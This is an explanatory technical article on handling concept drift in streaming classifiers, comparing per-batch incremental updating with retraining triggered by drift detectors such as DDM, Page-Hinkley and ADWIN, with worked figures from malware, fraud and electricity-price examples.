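# Retraining after a drift alarm or updating on every batch: how to keep a streaming classifier accurate

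## What concept drift does to a classifier, and the ways to respond

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as payments into fraudulent or genuine. Engineers usually train it on past examples whose classes they know. In many uses, new examples then arrive continuously, in what is called a data stream, and the classifier has to label each as it arrives. But conditions change, and the relation between inputs and classes in the training data may stop holding. Researchers call this concept drift, and it usually causes the classifier to make more and more mistakes.

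One way to respond to concept drift is to adjust the model a little with every new batch of labelled examples. The other is to leave the model alone until a statistical test signals a change, and then train a new model to replace it.

Android malware gives an idea of how large the problem can be. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (2015 is missing), about 37% of them malware. They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. For the labels they relied on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines: an app with no detections counted as benign, one with four or more as malware. They then trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year as a test, and never changed the models afterwards. The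 results for LightGBM, a method that adds up many small decision trees, were these:

| Apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013–14 | 97.5 | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a classifier catches most of the malware and is usually right when it flags an app. The drop here came almost entirely from missed malware. In the last period the model missed almost two of every three malicious apps, while its false alarms became slightly rarer, so an operator who relied on complaints from the makers of harmless apps would not have noticed the problem.

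The decline was also uneven. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, were better from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found a similar pattern. When they trained LightGBM only on apps from 2013, its F1 fell from 91.6 on apps from 2014 to 40.3 for 2016–17 and 35.7 for 2018–25. Some of their other models scored higher for 2018–25 than for 2016–17. The two studies share several authors and draw on the same archive of apps, so the second is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be.

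A falling score does not by itself prove drift. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, point out that a model that generalised poorly from the start, or a noisy stretch of data, can produce the same decline. In the malware case, the score of 97.5 on the held-back months is evidence against poor generalisation. The mix of classes may also have lowered the score, because malware was scarce in several of the later years and scarcity alone lowers F1. But it cannot explain the percentage of malware missed, which is calculated from malicious apps only.

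### What changes when a concept drifts

A stream is an endless sequence of pairs (Xₜ, yₜ), where Xₜ is the input at time t and yₜ is its label. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) treat each pair as a draw from a distribution pₜ(X, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label at time t. This distribution is the concept, and drift is any change in it. The width of a drift is the number of examples between its start and its end.

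The distribution splits into two factors:

p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X)

The factor p(X) describes which inputs turn up, and p(y | X) describes how likely each label is for a given input. Either can change without the other, but according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), both change together in many applications. A change in p(y | X) is called real drift, or concept drift in the narrower sense, while a change in p(X) alone is called virtual drift.

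*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reader who wants a filter for property news. The reader is looking for a flat, so articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If the news site hires a new editor and the writing style changes, the inputs look different but the same topics stay relevant. If the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, the labels swap even if the articles don't change. The old decision rule becomes wrong only in the second case. That case is also harder to notice, because a program can detect a new writing style from the articles alone, but a change in the reader's interests typically shows up only once true labels come in.

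Virtual drift can be harmful. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes an "expansionary" kind, in which inputs start to arrive from a region absent from the model's training data. The true rule for that region may have been the same all along, but the model had no examples to learn it from.

A change in how common the classes are can also change the best label for an input. Suppose a certain pattern appears in 10% of fraudulent payments and 1% of genuine ones. If half of all payments are fraudulent, a payment with the pattern has a 91% probability of being fraudulent. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, the probability is 9%. The best label for the pattern changes from fraudulent to genuine, even though neither the fraudsters nor the honest customers have changed their habits. Souza and colleagues note that this happens where the classes overlap heavily.

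Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time.

- **Abrupt drift** is a sudden switch to a new concept. A chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, and from the next reading on the same number means something else.
- **Gradual drift** is a slow passage. The property reader moves from houses to holiday homes but keeps returning to the old interest for a while, so that examples of both concepts arrive mixed, with a growing share from the new one.
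- **Recurring drift** is the return of an old concept. Baier, Kellner and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Scheme*, give the sale of air conditioners in summer as an example.

Many authors also distinguish incremental drift, in which the concept passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), gradual drift involves two distinct processes that alternate in generating the data, while incremental drift involves a single process that changes slightly at each step. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) mentions that some researchers treat incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift.

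How useful old examples remain depends on the pattern of drift. After an abrupt drift, they mislead the classifier immediately. During a gradual drift, they stay partly right for a long time, and if the old concept is going to return, discarding them loses useful data. Gama and colleagues observe that many methods assume sudden drifts that never recur, while real streams often mix several types. A single odd example is not drift, and a model that reacts to it is fitting noise.

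### What sets off a change, and what the change is

The simplest response to drift is to leave the model unchanged. Researchers use a static model like this, such as the LightGBM classifier above, as a baseline. Incremental updating adjusts the existing model with each new example or small batch. Retraining discards the model and fits a new one on stored data. Scheduled retraining happens at fixed intervals, whether or not drift has occurred. Alarm-triggered retraining happens when a drift detector, a statistical test that usually monitors the model's errors, signals a change.

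These names run together two decisions that are independent of each other. An engineer has to choose what sets off a change to the model, and also what the change consists of. Baier and colleagues kept the two apart when they forecast demand for taxis in New York. They let either the calendar (every quarter or every year) or a drift detector start the adaptation, and under each of these triggers they tried both updating the model and retraining it. With one more row, for methods that act on all new data, their scheme looks like this:

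| What sets off the change | Update the existing model | Fit a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Every new example or batch | Incremental updating | Refitting at every step on a window of recent examples |
| A clock | Quarterly or yearly updating | Scheduled retraining |
| An alarm from a drift detector | Alarm-triggered updating | Alarm-triggered retraining |

Updating on every batch and retraining after an alarm differ in both the trigger and the kind of change made to the classifier. An experiment that compares only these two methods therefore can't show which difference made one perform better.

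The categories in the table can overlap. If labelled data arrive once a quarter, "every batch" and "a clock" describe the same schedule. Some updates also fall between the two columns, as when a decision tree drops one outdated branch and keeps the rest. Gama and colleagues divide strategies more coarsely into "blind" ones, which adapt without checking for a change, and "informed" ones, which wait for a trigger. The first two rows are both blind.

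How much a new model still reflects the old concept depends on forgetting, which is any mechanism that reduces the influence of old examples. In the taxi study, every retraining used the latest two years of data, so an alarm on 10 July 2012 would lead to a model fitted on records going back to 10 July 2010. If the drift began only shortly before the alarm, most of those records would still reflect the old concept. Other systems merge the new data with everything they have stored, so the new model averages over concepts that may no longer apply. In incremental learners without an explicit way to forget, the old concept fades only as new examples dilute it.

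A per-example learner updates after every labelled example, while a per-batch learner first collects a batch of them. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) summarises the drawbacks of each. Per-batch learning requires someone to choose the batch size, and it can't learn from the latest examples until the batch is full. Per-example learning needs many examples before it gets a concept right, and it has fewer established methods for evaluating a model, correcting its biases or explaining its decisions. The paper uses "batch incremental" both for systems that update the old model and for systems that train a new one on each batch, so a result for "batch incremental" learning may be a result for retraining.

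The usual argument for updating after every example is that the model adapts at once and no examples need to be stored. Both advantages shrink when labels come late. A bank may not learn for days or weeks whether a card payment was fraudulent, unless the cardholder reports it sooner. In credit scoring, Gama and colleagues note, a borrower's true label may take a year to arrive. Because of this label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of its true label, every supervised method must store examples until their labels arrive. The wait also delays any detector that relies on the model's errors.

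### How researchers score a classifier on a stream

Cross-validation, the standard test for an ordinary classifier, repeatedly splits the data into different training and test sets. On a stream, this would let a model train on later examples and be tested on earlier ones. Researchers therefore use test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts each example's label, and the evaluator scores the prediction against the true label before the model learns from that example. If the label is late, the evaluator stores the original prediction and scores it when the label arrives.

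The simplest summary of a streaming classifier's performance is the share of its predictions that have been correct since the stream began. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) warns that this figure is slow to reflect a change because all earlier predictions influence it. If a model gets 90% of its first 9,000 examples right and, after an abrupt drift, 50% of the next 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 86%. Its accuracy over a window of the latest 1,000 examples is 50%. Some authors reserve "prequential" for versions that use such a window or give older predictions less weight.

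Even over the right stretch of data, accuracy can mislead when one class is much rarer than the others. Amekoe and colleagues worked with about 6.5 million bank transfers, of which fewer than 0.10% were fraudulent. A classifier that labeled every transfer genuine would be more than 99.9% accurate and catch no fraud.

Another cause is that neighbouring labels are often alike. In Electricity, probably the most widely used test stream, the task is to predict whether the price of power in New South Wales, Australia, will rise or fall, and the stream contains long runs of the same answer. Souza and colleagues report that repeating the previous label is right 85.33% of the time. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, reached 81.23% with a drift detector attached. Such runs may also make frequent updating look better than it is, because a model that changes after every label can gain accuracy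 just by favouring the latest class, whether or not the concept has drifted.

Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c), corrects for agreement by chance. Here p₀ is the classifier's accuracy and p_c is the accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the classifier does. A perfect classifier scores 1, and the program that calls every transfer genuine scores 0. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) finds kappa useful for exposing models that always give the same answer, but finds that it sometimes penalizes mistakes in difficult data too heavily.

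Kappa also doesn't correct for runs of equal labels. A variant, kappa-temporal, does this by replacing p_c with the accuracy of repeating the previous label. On the Electricity figures, Naive Bayes with its detector gets (0.8123 − 0.8533) / (1 − 0.8533), or about −0.28. The score is negative because the classifier's 81.23% accuracy is lower than the 85.33% achieved by repeating the previous label.

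## The case for updating on every batch

When a model learns from every labelled batch, nobody has to decide whether the concept has drifted. The model adapts even to drift too slow for a statistical test to detect. Each label also influences the model as soon as it arrives, rather than only after an alarm triggers retraining.

The work per example is also small. To train a logistic regression on the Android apps described earlier, which have 4,561 yes-or-no features each, a program has to keep 4,562 numbers in memory and adjust them once per app. To retrain on the whole collection, it would have to store more than 4.5 billion feature values and go through them again each time.

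Logistic regression, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree can all be updated on every batch, but they differ in how exact the updates are and how they treat old examples.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight. For an input x and weights θ, it estimates the probability of class 1 as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

where θ·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. One of the "features" is a constant 1, which lets the model shift all its estimates up or down. Stochastic gradient descent trains the model by nudging the weights after each example, in the direction that reduces the error on that example:

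θ ← θ + λ (y − p) x

Here y is the true label, 0 or 1, and λ is the step size. Suppose all weights start at 0 and λ is 0.1. The first payment shows a pattern and turns out to be fraudulent. The model had given it a fraud probability of 0.5, so the constant's weight and the pattern's weight each rise by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. The same payment would now get a probability of 0.525. To update once per batch, a program averages (y − p)x over the batch and takes a single step.

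The step size controls how long old examples matter. This is easiest to see in a model that only estimates how common a class is, with the update θ ← θ + λ(y − θ). Rearranged, this is

θ ← (1 − λ) θ + λ y

so each new label multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.01, the influence of a label halves every 69 examples, and after 500 examples less than 1% of it remains. If λ instead shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of examples so far, the same formula produces the plain average of all labels, and the first counts as much as the latest. Engineers who train on a fixed dataset often shrink the step size so that the weights settle down. On a drifting stream, this would make the model react more and more slowly.

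In a full logistic regression, the influence of old examples fades unevenly. A small difference that they left in the weights shrinks only in the direction of the new input x. If apps stop requesting a certain permission, its feature is always 0, so its weight no longer changes. If the permission comes back years later, the model will still use the old weight.

### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes works with counts. With yes-or-no features, it stores the number of examples in each class and, for each class, the number of examples that had each feature. It then picks the class y with the largest value of

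P(y) · P(x₁ | y) · P(x₂ | y) · … · P(x_d | y)

and reads every factor off the counts. The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent of each other within a class. To learn from a new example, a program adds 1 to each count that the example matches. This update is exact: the final counts are the same whether the examples came one by one, in batches or all at once, and in whatever order.

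But because order makes no difference, plain counts give old payments as much weight as new ones. Suppose a pattern appeared in 10% of the first 9,000 fraudulent payments, and then fraudsters changed their methods and it appeared in 50% of the next 1,000. The estimated frequency would be (900 + 500) / 10,000, or 14%. It would reach 30%, halfway to the new value, only after 9,000 frauds since the change. If the model had seen 90,000 frauds before the change, it would need another 90,000 to get there, so the model adapts more slowly the longer it has been running.

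In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) used two ways to make a classifier forget old examples. With a sliding window, the program keeps the latest W examples in a queue and, when an old example drops out, subtracts 1 from each count that example had raised. With a fading factor, the program multiplies every count by e^(−D), where D is a small number, before adding each new example. If D = 0.05, the counts never add up to more than about 20 examples' worth. Unlike the window, the fading factor doesn't require storing past examples.

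### The Hoeffding tree

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Ordinary tree-building programs scan the entire training set to choose each test. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) presented VFDT, a system that uses the Hoeffding tree algorithm to grow a tree from a stream with constant memory and constant time per example.

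The tree starts as a single leaf. Each leaf counts how often each feature value has occurred with each class. Naive Bayes uses the same counts, so many versions of the tree use it to predict the class at the leaves. The program can also use the counts to calculate each feature's information gain, which is how much a split on that feature would reduce the uncertainty about the class.

Suppose that feature A has a gain of 0.30 so far and feature B, the runner-up, has 0.18. The lead could be luck. The Hoeffding bound limits how far an average of n observations is likely to lie from its true value:

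ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R is the range of the quantity, which is 1 for information gain with two classes, and δ is the accepted risk of an error larger than ε. If A's lead over B is greater than ε, the leaf splits on A. In Weka, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, δ is 10⁻⁷ by default, so ε is about 0.20 after 200 examples and 0.09 after 1,000. With that default, a lead of 0.12 is enough for a split after about 560 examples.

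Two other settings affect when a leaf splits. Calculating the gains after every example would take a lot of computation, so the program does it only once per grace period, typically a few hundred examples. With a grace period of 200, the split on A would come at example 600. If two features are equally good, neither may ever get far enough ahead to cause a split, so the program splits anyway once ε falls below a tie threshold. With Weka's default threshold of 0.05, this takes 3,224 examples at a single leaf, and such forced splits are common in practice.

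In 2015 the paper won a test-of-time award. The award committee, quoted in a blog post also titled *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (2015), praised the paper's guarantee that with infinitely many examples the tree becomes nearly identical to one from a non-incremental learner. The guarantee assumes that the concept stays the same. If it drifts, the old splits remain, and new examples can only add branches below them. To handle drift, Hulten, Spencer and Domingos (2001) added a sliding window in *Mining time-changing data streams*. When an old subtree starts to look questionable, their system grows an alternative alongside it and switches to the new one once it is more accurate. The resulting tree is about as accurate as one rebuilt from the window after every example, but the work per example doesn't grow with the size of the window.

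*Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018) describes a variant of VFDT that splits sooner and can later revise its splits. The variant made fewer errors than VFDT on most of the benchmarks.

In *Learning from Data Streams*, Read and Žliobaitė (2022) call Hoeffding trees mathematically unjustified for streams, slow to grow, and inflexible once grown. Their mathematical objection is that the Hoeffding bound holds for averages of independent observations, and information gain is not such an average. They suspect that the good results with Hoeffding trees come mostly from the ensembles (groups of models that vote) in which researchers usually place them, and from the simpler learners at the leaves.

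### How fast to forget

The window, the fading factor and the step size control how many recent examples effectively determine the model. If that number is small, the model follows changes quickly but its estimates are noisy.

If a feature's frequency in a class is near 50% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every example, an estimate from the latest W examples has a typical random error of 50/√W percentage points. It also lags behind the true frequency by about 0.05 × W points, because the average example in the window is W/2 steps old. Widening the window from 20 examples to 200 cuts the random error from 11 points to 3.5 but raises the lag from 1 point to 10. The combined squared error is smallest at a window of about 80. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 370.

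Abrupt drift needs a different calculation because a window of W examples still contains some from before the change until W new ones have arrived. Kuncheva and Žliobaitė calculated the best window size for an abrupt change between normally distributed classes, measuring the error over a fixed period around the change.

The right amount of forgetting also depends on how complex the model is. A very simple model has high bias, meaning it can't express the true rule even with unlimited data. A flexible model has high variance, meaning it picks up accidental patterns when data are scarce. Fast forgetting makes data scarce, so Zaidi and colleagues predicted that fast drift would favour fast forgetting and a simple model, and slow drift would favour slow forgetting and a flexible one.

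They tested this on artificial streams of 5,000 examples with 200 yes-or-no features, half of them pure noise. After every 10 examples, they shifted the probabilities of a random half of the features that they allowed to drift. They compared naive Bayes with two more flexible relatives: A1DE, which takes account of pairs of features, and A2DE, which takes account of triples. These were the average error rates, with the best window size for each method:

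| Size of each shift in probability | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (fast drift) | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| 0.01 (medium) | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.0005 (slow) | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

As predicted, the simplest method did best under fast drift and the most flexible did best under slow drift. The same methods did best when a fading factor replaced the window. When drift was fast, naive Bayes did best with the shortest window, 20 examples.

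The one exception to the prediction was that the two flexible methods did best with slow forgetting under fast drift. Zaidi and colleagues explain that the class and two of the features in their streams never drifted. The flexible methods couldn't keep up with the other features at all, so they gained most from estimating the stable part precisely. This suggests that different features may need different rates of forgetting.

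Anyone who updates on every batch with a fixed window or step size has to guess how fast the data will drift. Zaidi and colleagues had no algorithm for choosing these settings during the stream. With settings chosen in hindsight, their methods beat twelve standard ones on three of four real datasets, but they had not tuned the standard methods in the same way.

### Read's argument for continuous adaptation

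Read (2018) makes the best-developed argument for constant updating in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*. The popular approach at the time was to detect a drift, throw away all or part of a Hoeffding tree, and grow it again. Read thought the field had discarded gradient descent too early.

The argument starts from Read's observation that the examples in a drifting stream can't be independent of each other, although most of the literature assumed they were. Suppose that labels depend on the input and on a hidden concept, which switches at some unknown time. Recent examples then help show which concept currently applies. If a reader has just clicked on three articles about holiday homes, the next such article is more likely to be relevant. A stream with drift is therefore a kind of time series.

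On this view, the parameters of the true concept move along a path over time, and the learner has to track them. Read derives stochastic gradient descent as a computationally light approximation to recursive least squares, an adaptive filter, and interprets each step as a forecast of where the concept will be next.

Read also identifies problems with detecting drift and resetting the model. A detector fires only once errors have clearly increased, and by then the model may have made many bad predictions. Resetting removes the bias from the old concept, but the new model has seen few examples and so has high variance. Researchers reduce the variance by averaging over a large ensemble. If the drift continues, more alarms lead to more resets and larger ensembles, which require more computation. Gradient descent avoids this because it keeps the existing weights and adjusts them. Even an abrupt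 drift rarely replaces a concept with an unrelated one, so the old weights are usually a better starting point than a reset model.

Read first compared basic versions of three methods on artificial streams of 10,000 examples, in which any drift started at example 5,000. The methods were a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with a constant step size of 0.01, a Hoeffding tree, and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by its similarity to the latest 100 examples. The linear classifier used the hinge loss, a different error measure from that of logistic regression. Without drift, the tree made its first split only after about 7,000 examples, and its accuracy then jumped by ten percentage points. With drift, the tree recovered more slowly than the other two methods. Incremental drift barely affected the linear classifier, but the true boundary between the classes in these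 streams was straight, which is ideal for such a classifier.

Read then tried more powerful versions. Gradient descent now worked on products of up to three features, which let it learn curved boundaries. The nearest-neighbour method managed its own memory, and 100 Hoeffding trees with drift detectors formed an adaptive random forest. Their accuracies were:

| Stream | Nearest neighbours | Gradient descent | Forest with detectors |
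|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 79.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| CoverType (types of forest) | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Artificial, from a random tree | 78.8% | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| Artificial, constant incremental drift | 96.0% | 95.1% | 93.6% |

Gradient descent was competitive but came first on only one stream. It did not win under constant incremental drift, where Read recommends it most strongly. The two real datasets are also weak evidence about drift. On Electricity, gradient descent barely beat the 85.33% accuracy from repeating the previous label. CoverType has no natural time order, as Read and Žliobaitė later pointed out, so any drift in it comes from how someone sorted the file.

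The evidence on running time is stronger. The forest sometimes took ten times as long as the other methods, or longer, although Read acknowledges that faster implementations of the trees exist. But the speed of gradient descent depends on the number of features. Using products of up to three features turns CoverType's 54 features into more than 29,000, and would turn the Android apps' 4,561 features into almost 16 billion.

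### What researchers have said since

Even if a drifting stream is a time series, the drift need not be predictable. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, describe a stream in which a randomly chosen rule replaces the old one every N examples. Successive examples are dependent, as Read's argument requires, but nobody could predict the next rule from the earlier ones. A learner can adapt to each new rule only after seeing examples of it. Plain gradient descent has the same limitation under any drift, because it moves towards examples that have already arrived and so tends to lag behind a moving concept.

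The same stream is technically stationary, because its distribution never changes when averaged over all possible outcomes of the random choices. Hinder and colleagues conclude that non-stationarity, the usual notion of change in time-series analysis, is the wrong definition of drift for dependent data. They suggest looking for changes that make retraining necessary. A regular seasonal cycle would not count if the model already allowed for it.

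Read's position had also become more cautious by 2022. In their overview, Read and Žliobaitė define drift as unforeseeable, so it cannot be forecast. They also write that "online learning should be avoided if it can be". By online learning they mean a strict regime in which the model must change after every example and the program stores nothing.

They give three reasons. True labels rarely come quickly enough outside forecasting, where the answer becomes available with time. The first example of a new concept is the model's only information about it, but the thousandth adds very little, so there is no hurry to include it. A model that learns from whatever arrives is also open to manipulation. They cite a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from its users and had to go offline within hours.

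Updating in small batches avoids some of these objections. Read and Žliobaitė still consider incremental adaptation "almost certainly best" where a concept drifts almost constantly, and they name gradient descent and nearest neighbours as obvious candidates. Other researchers have connected stream learning with time-series analysis, for example in *Towards time-evolving analytics*.

### Exact updates and the order of arrival

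Naive Bayes gives the same model whether it learns incrementally or all at once, but few of the stronger learners do. XGBoost and LightGBM build their trees in sequence, and each tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones make on the training data. If new data would change the first tree, all the later trees are correcting the wrong errors, and an exact update would require retraining from scratch.

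In *Adaptive XGBoost for Evolving Data Streams*, Montiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2020) settled for an approximation that trains one new tree on each batch to correct the errors of the existing trees. Once the ensemble is full, new trees replace old ones. Batches start tiny and double in size up to a maximum, so the method can start predicting early. In their experiments, with 30 trees and batches of up to 1,000 examples, replacing a full ensemble takes 30,000 examples. They worried that this might be too slow for fast drift and also tried adding a drift detector, but a version without one ranked first in their comparison with other batch-based methods.

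An engineer who updates a model incrementally may have to use a weaker learner or an approximate version of a strong one, which can lose more accuracy than the updating gains. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) reports that traditional batch learners often outperform methods designed for drift. This finding also weakens the case for drift detectors.

A second objection is that the order in which examples arrive can distort an incremental learner's estimates. Engineers who train on a stored dataset by gradient descent usually shuffle it and go through it many times, but an incremental learner typically sees each example once, in order of arrival. Suppose half of all payments under review are fraudulent, and a model estimates that share with a step size of 0.01. If 100 genuine payments happen to arrive in a row, the estimate falls from 50% to 18%, even though the concept has not changed. A smaller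 step size would reduce the drop, but the model would also follow a real drift more slowly.

Early examples can also have too much influence. The first few hundred or thousand examples determine the test at the root of a Hoeffding tree, and every later example passes through it. When a leaf splits, the new leaves must build their feature counts from scratch, because the program has not kept the examples. Every label influences an incremental learner, but a learner with stored data can use the same label repeatedly.

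Keeping a buffer of recent examples and revisiting them in random order reduces both problems. Read and Žliobaitė see little reason not to keep one, since a device with enough memory for a model almost certainly has room for some training examples. But a buffer reduces the storage savings, and someone has to decide how far back it should reach.

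## The case for retraining only when an alarm fires

With alarm-triggered retraining, a single fixed model makes every prediction until a drift detector signals a change. Engineers can test that model thoroughly before it goes into service. If a customer later complains about a blocked payment, the bank can run the payment through the same model again and get the same result. If the model changed after every batch, the bank would have to store each version to do this, and test results for one version might not hold for later ones. Hostile users also can't gradually shift a fixed model, although they can still plant misleading examples in the data for the next retraining.

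Retraining works with any learner, whereas only a few algorithms can update incrementally, as Baier, Reimold and Kühl (2020) point out in *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining*. An engineer who retrains can use XGBoost or LightGBM without approximations, and the order in which the examples arrived matters much less. Sometimes the model has already been chosen. In *Time to Retrain?*, a study with the telecoms company Ericsson, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) report that users are hard to persuade to give up a model that already suits their task.

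Between alarms, the only extra work is running the detector, which may need as little as a few numbers in memory. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* credits this approach with saving memory and processor time. Skipping an update saves little computation for a logistic regression, which needs just a gradient step, but much more for a large ensemble of trees. Fewer new models also mean fewer rounds of testing and approval.

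Finally, a new model can drop the old concept at once. In the earlier naive Bayes example, the estimate from plain counts took 9,000 more frauds to move halfway to a pattern's new frequency of 50%. A model trained only on frauds since the change would estimate about 50% from the start, with a typical random error of 5 percentage points after 100 frauds.

To get these benefits, engineers need a detector that fires soon after a real change and rarely at other times.

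### How three common detectors work

Gama, Medas and colleagues presented the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It tracks the model's error rate p since the last reset. After i examples, the standard deviation of that rate is

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

If the concept is stable, the error rate of a model that is still learning should fall or level off. DDM therefore remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min, and compares the current values with them:

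- **Warning:** p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- **Alarm:** p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

Suppose a model has had a 10% error rate over 1,000 examples. Then p_min is 0.10 and s_min is about 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the alarm level is 0.128. If the error rate jumps to 50%, and errors arrive at exactly that rate, DDM gives a warning after 24 examples and an alarm after 49. If the error rate rises only to 15%, the warning comes after 255 examples and the alarm after 699.

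The delays are longer after a longer stable period, because p is an average over every prediction since the last reset. After 10,000 examples at 10% error instead of 1,000, the alarm fires 151 examples after the jump to 50% and about 1,400 examples after the rise to 15%.

The Page-Hinkley test, whose origins go back to 1954, adds up the errors in excess of the average. Let x_k be 1 if the model gets example k wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let x̄_k be the average of the first k results. The test keeps the sum

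m_t = Σ (x_k − x̄_k − δ), for k = 1 to t

where δ is a small tolerance. While the error rate is stable, the sum sinks by about δ per example. When the error rate rises, the sum climbs, and the test raises an alarm once m_t is more than λ above its lowest value so far. A λ of 50 means, roughly, that the model has to make 50 more errors than its average would predict.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and checks many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ examples and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

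ε = √((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2)

it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Here n is n₀ + n₁, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm at each step. The formula is a version of the Hoeffding bound. Read and Žliobaitė's objection to the bound in Hoeffding trees, that information gain is not an average, does not apply here because an error rate is one. The results still have to be independent of each other. To save memory, ADWIN stores totals for blocks of examples instead of every single result.

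For the same 1,000 examples at 10% error, the formulas give these delays between the change and the alarm, in examples:

| Detector | Error jumps to 50% | Error rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 49 | 699 |
| Page-Hinkley (δ = 0.005, λ = 50) | 136 | about 2,500 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | 48 | no alarm |

Detection depends as much on the settings as on the method. With λ at 20, Page-Hinkley would detect the jump after 52 examples. ADWIN misses the smaller rise because 1,000 old examples are too few to establish a difference of 5 percentage points at such a low accepted risk of a false alarm. With 10,000 old examples, it would raise the alarm after about 5,300 new ones.

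### The first tests of DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM with three learners on eight artificial streams. Each concept lasted 1,000 examples, and in most of the streams the next concept swapped the two classes. On one such stream, Sine1, the detector cut the final error of a decision tree from 49.0% to 8.1% and that of a neural network from 48.9% to 1.9%. The third learner, a simple linear classifier called a perceptron, gained little on any stream and did slightly worse with the detector on three of them.

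The models without a detector had no way to forget old data. Once the classes swap, the old and new examples contradict each other, which explains why the error rates were close to those of a coin toss. The experiment shows that dropping old data helps after a complete reversal, but it doesn't compare DDM with an incremental learner that forgets.

DDM was also tested on the Electricity data. A decision tree trained on the 3,836 most recent examples, which DDM had selected, had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on the whole history and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. The best of 134 different starting points for the training data, picked with knowledge of the answers, only equalled DDM's result. But a day in this dataset has just 48 half-hour periods, so those percentages correspond to five, nine and six mistakes. The final week is better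 evidence because it has 336 periods. Over that week, the tree with DDM made about 67 mistakes, against 79 with the whole history and 83 with the last year.

On census data collected at a single point in time, where no drift should exist, DDM never raised an alarm.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm replaces a good model with one trained on fewer examples. Gama, Medas and colleagues describe DDM's alarm level as 99% confidence, but that figure applies to a single check, and DDM checks after every example. DDM also compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, which may have been luck. A model with a true error rate of 10% has a 4% chance of getting its first 30 predictions right. If it does, p_min and s_min are both 0, and its next mistake counts as drift.

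Engineers can wait longer before the first check or raise the thresholds. *Concept Drift Detector Examples*, from the Python library Menelaus, requires at least 100 samples before DDM may fire and sets the warning at 7 standard deviations and the alarm at 10. The documentation in effect calls these values "somewhat arbitrary", since nobody tuned them for the data.

One change can also cause several alarms. In the library's ADWIN example, the drift runs from example 1,000 to 1,250. ADWIN shortens its window after the first alarm, but the window still contains results from the old concept, so the alarms continue until most of those results have dropped out. The example code trains a new model at each alarm.

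Missed alarms are harder to notice. If the error rate in the DDM example rises permanently from 10% to 12%, p + s peaks at about 0.121 on average. That is high enough to trigger a warning but below the alarm level of 0.128, so the model could keep making a fifth more mistakes than before without being retrained.

A rare class makes the problem worse. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine payments. Its error rate is 1.01%. If fraudsters change their methods and the model then catches only 10% of the frauds, the error rate rises to 1.09%. After 10,000 examples of normal operation, that rise would on average not even bring DDM to its warning level. The Linear Four Rates detector addresses this by monitoring the results for the two classes separately and firing if any of its four rates moves far enough from earlier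 performance.

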